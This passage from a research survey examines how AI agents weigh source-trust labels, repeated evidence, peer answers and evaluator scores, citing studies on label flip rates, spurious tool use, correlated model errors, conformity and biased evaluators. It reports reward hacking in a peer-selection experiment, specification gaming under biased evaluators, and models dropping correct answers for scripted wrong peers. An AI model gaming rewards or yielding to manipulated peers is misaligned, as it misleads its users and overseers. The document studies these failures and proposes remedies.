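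A flip can correct a mistake. The trained 4B model wrongly supported a claim that people had not practised social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. Raising the label on a Facebook post from LOW to HIGH changed the verdict to REFUTES, which was correct. The flip rate therefore measures how much the model depends on the labels, not how many errors they cause.

### Why stating the rule raised the flip rate

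The second prompt includes the instruction "Do not let the trust label flip the verdict." This prompt raised the flip rate in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. For the trained 4B model on AVeriTeC, the rate rose from 8.9% to 20.0%, and 18.6 of those 20 points were switches to or from NEI.

The prompt also tells the model to ask for more searching "rather than committing to a definitive verdict" if the only evidence comes from low-trust sources. This conflicts with the rule when the swap turns every HIGH label into LOW, because the model can't both keep its verdict and avoid committing to one. The models often abstained, as the instruction about low-trust sources suggests.

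The experiment therefore doesn't show whether stating the rule alone would work. Under the weaker contract, the trained 4B model's reversals fell slightly with this prompt, from 1.9% to 1.4%, while Veri-R1's rose from 2.6% to 6.0%.

### Source preferences in general-purpose models

Models can respond to a source's identity without being trained in fact-checking. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. Both facts were equally plausible, so the source was the only reason to choose one. Eleven of the models preferred facts from government agencies and newspapers to facts from private individuals and social media users.

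Repetition could reverse this preference. When the same social media user's table appeared twice beside a single government table, all 13 models favoured the repeated version. The repeat shifted the answer probabilities by an average of 30 percentage points, almost as much as a second table from a different user (34 points). Showing the table once with two users named above it shifted them by only 6 points. The models responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources behind it. As in the homework example, a second copy from the same user adds no evidence.

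Other counterfactual tests change only the description of the source. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements under different claims about who had written them. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model's explanation, that a Chinese author should not hold that view, has no bearing on the argument. According to *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), source preferences can completely override the content.

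*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) tested a subtler change, replacing "learned" with "someone said" before the same information. The models' probability estimates moved less, which is reasonable for weaker evidence. But they also moved in the wrong direction more often, which weaker evidence doesn't justify.

### What reinforcement learning added

Su and colleagues trained their Qwen3 models briefly with GRPO, which scores each answer against other answers to the same question. The reward covered the answer format, the correctness of the verdict and the choice of evidence to cite, but not trust. Training raised the 8B model's flip rate in all six settings and in all five training runs. In the main setting, the flip rate rose from 10.5% to 15.0%, while accuracy fell only from 67.0% to 65.1%. For the 4B model, the changes were small and went in both directions.

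The whole increase in the main setting came from switches to or from abstention (NEI), which doubled, while reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. Someone who accepts the weaker contract could therefore say that training improved the 8B model.

The likely cause is in the training data. All 311 training claims with a LOW source had a correct verdict of REFUTES, and claims whose correct verdict was SUPPORTS or NEI had only HIGH sources. A model could therefore earn reward by treating LOW as a sign of falsehood. Since the reward itself was correct, this would be the sound-reward route to a shortcut.

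However, this explanation doesn't fit the details well. A model that had learned to link LOW with REFUTES should switch to REFUTES when the labels get worse, but the trained 8B model's extra switches mainly involved NEI, a verdict that never accompanied a LOW label in training. The data also contained an equally reliable shortcut. All 211 REFUTES claims came from CONFACT and all the others from SciFact, so the model could have identified the REFUTES claims by subject and style without reading a label.

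A general shift towards abstention might explain more. Su and colleagues sampled the training claims to raise the share of NEI from 14.5% to 30%, and the 8B model answered NEI on 16% of test claims before training and 26% after. If a model abstains more readily, a worse label could change more of its verdicts to NEI. The researchers didn't test either explanation. They suggest training on data in which labels and verdicts are unrelated, which would show how much the correlation matters.

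Veri-R1's high flip rates are also hard to attribute to such a correlation. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained the model to search a trusted collection of documents, and the reward didn't use trust labels. To discourage shortcuts, a correct SUPPORTS or REFUTES verdict earned full credit only if the model cited all the evidence in the answer key, and half credit if it cited more than half. This rewards finding the right passages, but it doesn't test whether the verdict would change under a different label. Su and colleagues used their own prompt format with Veri-R1 and didn't test the model it was built from, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning created the dependence on labels.

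### Training on swapped pairs

To weaken the shortcut, Su and colleagues included each labelled training claim twice, once with its original labels and once with the labels swapped, and kept the correct verdict the same. For example, a claim that two HIGH sources support also appears with those sources labelled LOW, and the answer is still SUPPORTS. HIGH and LOW therefore predict each verdict equally well across the enlarged training set. The reward doesn't change, and it doesn't discourage the model from adjusting its confidence or search requests.

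GRPO scores the attempts at each version separately. If the model answers correctly every time with HIGH labels but only half the time with LOW labels, the verdict reward provides a training signal only on the LOW version, where the label misled the model.

In the 4B model, this lowered the flip rate in the main setting from 8.9% to 7.8%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 61.7% to 62.3%. About 66 verdicts changed per run instead of 72. The reduction was statistically significant in four of the six settings, where it ranged from 7% to 35% of the original rate. Removing all labels, a change absent from training, now altered 6.5% of the model's verdicts instead of 7.9%. When HIGH labels were changed to MEDIUM and MEDIUM labels to LOW, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

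Nearly all of the gain in the main setting came from fewer abstentions. Reversals stayed at 1.9%, and most of the persistent failures remained. Of 29 claims that had flipped in at least four of five ordinary training runs, 23 flipped in all three runs with swapped pairs.

Two rewards aimed directly at the problem did no better, and neither lowered the flip rate in the main setting. The first rewarded confidence and search requests that followed the labels, along with verdicts that matched a separate model's reading of the evidence. It looked successful in a pilot with a single training run, but the improvement disappeared over five runs. The second gave a bonus when the verdicts on both versions were correct and a penalty when they differed.

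At 8B, training on swapped pairs had no detectable effect in any setting. In the main setting, the flip rate was 14.7% instead of 15.0% (95% interval for the difference −2.2 to +1.3 percentage points), and reversals rose slightly. Su and colleagues suggest that the training may have been too weak, since it ran for the same 25 steps as at 4B but with a quarter of the learning rate. They had lowered the rate because the original one made 8B training unstable.

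Schuster and colleagues used paired examples differently, to reduce the effect of repetition. They trained a 4B Gemma model to match, when a table in the evidence was repeated, the answers the original model gave without the repeat. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 78% to 79% on kinds of source not seen in training. Because the original model's answers were the target, the method preserves that model's source preferences, whether or not they are sound.

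### Tags that trigger needless searches

An irrelevant cue can also change what an agent does before it answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B Qwen model to use a web search tool and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from Python. They added a tag, such as a line resembling a reference to a web index, to every factual question. They then put the same tag on maths problems and measured how much more often the agent searched.

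On the GSM8K set of maths problems, the web-index tag raised the agent's search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. On DeepMath, a harder set, the rate rose by 19.9 percentage points. An agent trained without the tag barely reacted to it. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it. A test of final answers would have almost missed the extra searching, since the agent could search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. Another tag, an instruction about how to format the answer, reduced accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

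Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, putting tags that suggested programming on the maths problems in training and then on factual questions in the test. These agents made only a few more Python calls than agents trained without the tags. The shortcut formed only for search, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the agent having learned to use that tool well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

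The meaning of the tag also mattered. When programming tags accompanied the factual questions in training, they later raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points, although the agent had learned to search. Search-related tags on the maths problems caused no clear increase in Python use. The shortcut plausibly requires competence with the tool, but the agents learned only one of the two tools well. Training an agent until it used Python reliably, then repeating the test, would separate the effect of competence from that of other differences between the tools.

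Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the formatting instruction accompanied questions that called for search.

| Share of tagged training questions that called for search | Extra searching on DeepMath | Extra searching on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

*Results from Yang and colleagues, in percentage points.*

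The shortcut was clear at 80% and almost absent at 70%. If such thresholds are common, a designer might need only a moderate share of counterexamples rather than a perfectly balanced training set. But these figures come from one tag and one training run per row, and Su and colleagues' failed pilot showed how misleading a single run can be. The threshold may also change with longer training or a different cue.

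To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues rewarded the choice of tool as well as the answer. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary, meaning that a competent model couldn't answer correctly without it. The total reward was

$$r_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{task}}-0.5\,n_{\text{needless}},$$

where the task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and *n* counts the needless calls. A correct answer after one needless search earns 0.5 instead of 1, so the two are no longer equal in training. After two needless searches, a correct answer earns no more than a wrong answer without any.

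With this reward, the tags raised searching on maths problems by at most 0.3 percentage points, and accuracy either improved or stayed about the same as without the tags. However, Yang and colleagues report these agents' results only on maths, where search is never needed. An agent that had stopped searching would have scored just as well on that measure. Testing the same agents on factual questions would show whether they still search when they should.

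## Agents that follow a panel of peers or evaluators

An agent that can't rely on one source, or on the label attached to it, can ask several and follow the majority. The mathematical case for this is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If the voters on a yes-or-no question are equally accurate, each is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, then a majority is right more often than any one voter. Its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. With five judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has probability

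$$10(0.7^3)(0.3^2)+5(0.7^4)(0.3)+0.7^5=0.837.$$

If all five judges always make the same errors, the panel is no more accurate than one judge, at 70%. Now suppose the five repeat a common source on half the questions and judge independently on the other half, and that the source is also right 70% of the time.

| Errors | Majority is right | Votes that are unanimous | Unanimous vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
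| Independent | 84% | 17% | 99% |
| Shared on half the questions | 77% | 59% | 74% |
| Always shared | 70% | 100% | 70% |

*Calculated for five judges with 70% accuracy and two possible answers.*

As judges share more of their errors, unanimous votes become more common and less reliable. In the middle row, a 4–1 vote is better evidence than a 5–0 vote, because judges who disagree can't all have been repeating the same source. The majority in a 4–1 vote is right 93% of the time.

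The margin matters more than the size of the panel. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority of independent voters with accuracy *p* that leads by *d* votes is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}.$$

When each judge is 70% accurate, a 3–2 majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge. An 8–6 majority is right 84.5% of the time, even with 14 judges.

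### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong option. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

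Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option can lead models that have little in common to the same mistake, which hurts a vote as much as shared training would. But if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked as sharing an error.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what such overlap costs a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.391. A panel of *k* such judges is worth

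$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes, in the sense that its average vote varies as much as the average of that many independent ones. For nine judges this gives 2.18. However many judges join, the figure can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges would have been right on 99.99%.

On the first dataset, the panel of nine judges scored 72.0%, almost the same as its best judge (71.8%). On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But identifying the best judge requires a set of correct answers to compare the judges against. Without one, the vote is still better than picking a judge at random on the first dataset, where the judges averaged 67.5%, by about 4.5 points on average.

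Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. That can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was also worth only about two votes when choosing the better of two answers, a separate task on which accuracy was much higher.

Models' errors also overlap in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. By Kohli's formula, those three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

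A panel whose members all run on the same model can still be useful if they receive different inputs. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identify members of the public speaking at city council meetings. All three used the same model but received different kinds of input, so they made different errors. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any classifier alone.

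### When two agents agree

People also use agreement between agents as a check. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one company. They report that when developers work with unfamiliar material, they trust results more if two different agents agree. They quote one participant, who gives both agents the same prompt and has "higher confidence" if the results are similar. The interviews don't show how common this habit is.

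Agreement between two agents is weaker evidence that their answer is right when they often err together. Suppose that two agents are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions. If their errors are independent, the two-source formula makes a matching answer right 98% of the time. If instead their errors correlate as strongly as those of Kohli's judges, and they choose the same option 60% of the time when both are wrong, as on HELM, a matching answer is right 92% of the time. That is still better than the 80% for one agent alone.

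Inferring that an answer is correct because agents agree on it is soundest when the agents use different models, gather their evidence separately and can't see each other's answers. Using the same prompt weakens the inference, because a false assumption in the prompt reaches both agents. Two independent reports that contain the same specific finding are good evidence for it, because there are many ways to get a detailed report wrong. A general resemblance between the reports shows little. If the reports contradict each other, at least one is wrong, however closely related the agents are.

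### Joining a wrong majority

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters decide independently, but in many systems an agent reads its peers' answers before giving its own. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, measured the effect on 23 open-weight models. They first had each model answer every question alone, then repeated the questions it had got right, adding scripted answers from supposed peers.

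| Scripted peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

*Share of correct answers that models abandoned for the peers' answer, from Hussain and Nielbo. MMLU covers general knowledge, GPQA covers difficult science, and SimpleQA asks for short facts without offering options.*

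For comparison, people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments conformed on about 32% of trials in which everyone else gave the same wrong answer, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). The tasks are too different to tell whether people or learned agents conform more.

Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers that a model had kept against a single wrong peer, four peers still reversed 14.7% of them on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. More accurate models changed their answers less often on both tests, but a model's size made no difference. Peers who expressed certainty were less persuasive than peers who just stated their answer.

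Commercial models conform too. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every model tested. Ten peers often had no more influence than five. The models readily adopted suggestions close to their own answers and mostly ignored distant ones.

Switching to the majority can be the right choice. If a model and four peers were independent and equally accurate, as in the example of the five judges, a 4–1 majority against the model would be right 93% of the time, so the model should switch. In the experiment, switching led to errors because the researchers had made the peers give wrong answers, and the model couldn't tell this from their agreement.

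Hussain and Nielbo measured two rates. *Resistance* is how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong, and *receptivity* is how often it drops a wrong answer when they are right. They tried five instructions meant to reduce conformity while still demanding an immediate answer. All five raised resistance but lowered receptivity. On MMLU, the strongest instruction from earlier research raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. Basta and colleagues saw a similar tradeoff when they told chatbots to hold firm against users.

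Letting the model reason step by step before answering raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6, but only in MMLU subjects where models can reliably work out the answer. Reasoning helps there because it produces evidence that doesn't come from the peers. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it improved one measure while worsening the other, as the other methods did.

### Learning which peers to trust

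An agent that can't solve a problem may still be able to tell who usually gets the answer right. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) first tested whether ordinary training teaches this skill. They trained small models on maths and coding questions with two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and showed the models the peers' answers from five earlier rounds. The reward depended only on the final answer.

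The models largely ignored the peers' track records. In the *Flip* setting, the peer with the good record answers wrongly and the other answers correctly. With the peers' reasoning visible, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on maths fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so it had been choosing whichever current answer looked better. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to 48.7%. When they gave answers without reasoning, it fell from 73.0% to 5.4%, although the same model scored 64.9% when trained to work alone. One of the two peers had always been right in training, so the model learned to pick between them as a shortcut, even though the reward was sound.

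Their remedy, epistemic context learning, splits the task into two stages:

1. The model reads only the earlier rounds and writes a profile of each peer's reliability.
2. It then reads the profiles, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the earlier rounds, and gives its own answer.

Because the first stage hides the new question, the model can't rate a peer by how plausible its latest answer looks. But the earlier answers in the record aren't marked right or wrong, so the model has to judge them from its own knowledge and may rate a peer highly for sharing the model's misconceptions. In a harder test with four peers, only one of them reliable, a trained Qwen3-8B identified the reliable one 86.7% of the time on MMLU-Pro questions and 40.0% of the time on the more difficult GPQA questions, compared with 25% for guessing.

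#### What training adds

Training rewards the model for naming the reliable peer in the first stage and for answering correctly in the second. In the two-peer maths test without visible reasoning, splitting the task into these two stages raised accuracy from 73.0% to 75.7%, and adding the reward for naming the peer raised it to 81.1%. When Zhou and colleagues added that reward without splitting the task, accuracy dropped to 62.2%. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which the model used clues in the current answers to guess the reliable peer.

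In the four-peer test, training helped Qwen3-8B much more than Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-8B rose from 70.0% to 83.3% on MMLU-Pro and from 35.0% to 50.0% on GPQA. Qwen3-4B fell from 84.4% to 82.2% on MMLU-Pro and rose from 62.5% to 67.5% on GPQA. The test sets were small, with 90 questions for MMLU-Pro and 40 for GPQA, so Qwen3-4B's five-point gain on GPQA is only two questions. Zhou and colleagues didn't train the larger models, and only prompted them to follow the two stages.

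#### When the trusted peer is wrong

| Model | Alone | Trusted peer right | Trusted peer wrong (Flip) | Drop | Drop on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6 | 96.7 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0 | 92.2 | 52.2 | 40.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 70.0 | 85.6 | 62.2 | 23.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 71.1 | 77.8 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0 | 85.6 | 81.1 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

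*Accuracy in per cent on MMLU-Pro, with drops in percentage points, from Zhou and colleagues. The peers gave answers without reasoning, and the models wrote free-form profiles.*

Gemini 3 Flash scored 39 points lower than it did with no peers, while GPT-5-mini stayed slightly above its unaided score. GPT-5-mini correctly named the reliable peer 98.9% of the time when asked, but it seems to have kept checking the answers for itself. It also gained less than Gemini or DeepSeek when the trusted peer was right.

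Based on the figures in the table, Gemini does better with the panel than alone as long as the trusted peer is wrong in fewer than about 22% of rounds. For DeepSeek, the limit is about 30%.

Zhou and colleagues take the sharp drops as confirmation that the models use the record. As with the inverted reasoning cue in Ancone and Chen's project, the drops show dependence but don't show that it is well judged. Five right answers out of five are limited evidence. If every level of accuracy is equally likely beforehand, a peer with that record has a 6/7 (86%) chance of getting the next answer right. Gemini is about that accurate on its own, so the record alone wouldn't justify overriding an answer that Gemini had good reason to believe. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the danger of relying too heavily on a peer that later fails or that an attacker compromises.

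### When most evaluators are biased

A panel can do more lasting damage when its members supply the reward. In *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained simulated agents that never saw the true reward, only scores from evaluators. In the main experiments, 80% of the evaluators were biased, which is far more bias than researchers have found in human preference data for chatbots.

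One test used a grid world with a goal worth 20 points, lava worth −50, and a "candy" square with a true value of −0.1. Biased evaluators scored the candy at +10 and the lava at only −1. Agents headed for the candy whether they learned from the average score or from the median, a common defence against extreme scores. The calculation below shows why, using ten evaluators' scores for the candy.

| Biased evaluators | Mean score | Median score |
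|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 1.92 | −0.1 |
| 4 of 10 | 3.94 | −0.1 |
| 6 of 10 | 5.96 | 10 |
| 8 of 10 | 7.98 | 10 |

*Calculated from the candy's true value and the biased score, without random noise.*

The median gives the true value as long as the biased evaluators are a minority. Once they are the majority, the honest scores are the outliers, and the median is further from the truth than the mean. Dawid–Skene, a standard method that estimates each evaluator's reliability from agreement with the others, also failed when most evaluators were biased. The biased evaluators agreed with one another, so the method rated them as reliable.

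If the action that evaluators prefer is worth Δ less than the best action, an agent that learns their preferences loses about Δ at every step, however long it trains. Ghasemi and Crowley call this permanent separation *objective decoupling*. It is a form of specification gaming.

#### Judging the evaluators

Ghasemi and Crowley's remedy, Epistemic Source Alignment, gives the agent a few fixed rules, which they call axioms, such as "lava is dangerous". At about one step in ten, the agent compares each evaluator's score *y* with the value *z* that the axiom assigns. It then updates that evaluator's weight *w*,

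$$w\leftarrow w\,e^{-\eta|y-z|},$$

and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. The number η sets how fast trust changes. The agent learns from the weighted average of the scores. At the lava, an honest evaluator reports −50 and loses no weight, while a biased one reports −1 and is off by 49. With η at 0.5, one check divides the biased evaluator's weight by about 40 billion before rescaling.

With this method, the grid-world agent learned to avoid the lava and reach the goal. In Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, 80% of evaluators penalised movement. An agent that learned from their average score stood still, while the agent with axioms learned to hop about as well as one trained on the true reward.

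#### Who supplies the axioms?

The designers wrote the axioms by hand, which Ghasemi and Crowley call the main limitation of their method. In Hopper, it isn't clear how much information the axiom gave the agent. The description of the experiment mentions a simple check for forward progress, but the list of settings gives the internal signal as the true reward. If the list is correct, the agent had access to the true reward at a tenth of its steps, and the result is little evidence of whether a few simple rules would be enough.

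The grid-world axiom was narrower than the true reward, but it worked because the same evaluators played down the lava and overpraised the candy. An evaluator who was honest about lava and dishonest about candy would have passed every check. Ghasemi and Crowley's proof assumes that honest evaluators match the axioms better, on average, than biased ones. They also prove that a strategic evaluator must give up most of its bias to keep its influence, but that proof assumes the axiom is an unbiased estimate of the true reward, and a rule about lava is not.

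The method also needs some honest evaluators. Ghasemi and Crowley report that when every evaluator was biased, all the weights fell towards zero and the agent behaved randomly instead of following the bias. This is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, in which the weights always sum to 1 and so can't all approach zero.

Random errors in the axioms slowed learning, but the method still worked. The experiments didn't include an axiom that was consistently wrong in one direction, but its effect can be calculated from the update rule. Suppose two of ten evaluators are honest and η is 0.5. If a sound axiom puts the honest evaluators one point closer to *z* than the others at each check, their share of the weight rises from 20% to 97% after ten checks. If a mistaken axiom puts them one point further away, their share falls below 0.2%. The agent would then give almost no weight to the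 only evaluators whose scores could have exposed the mistake.
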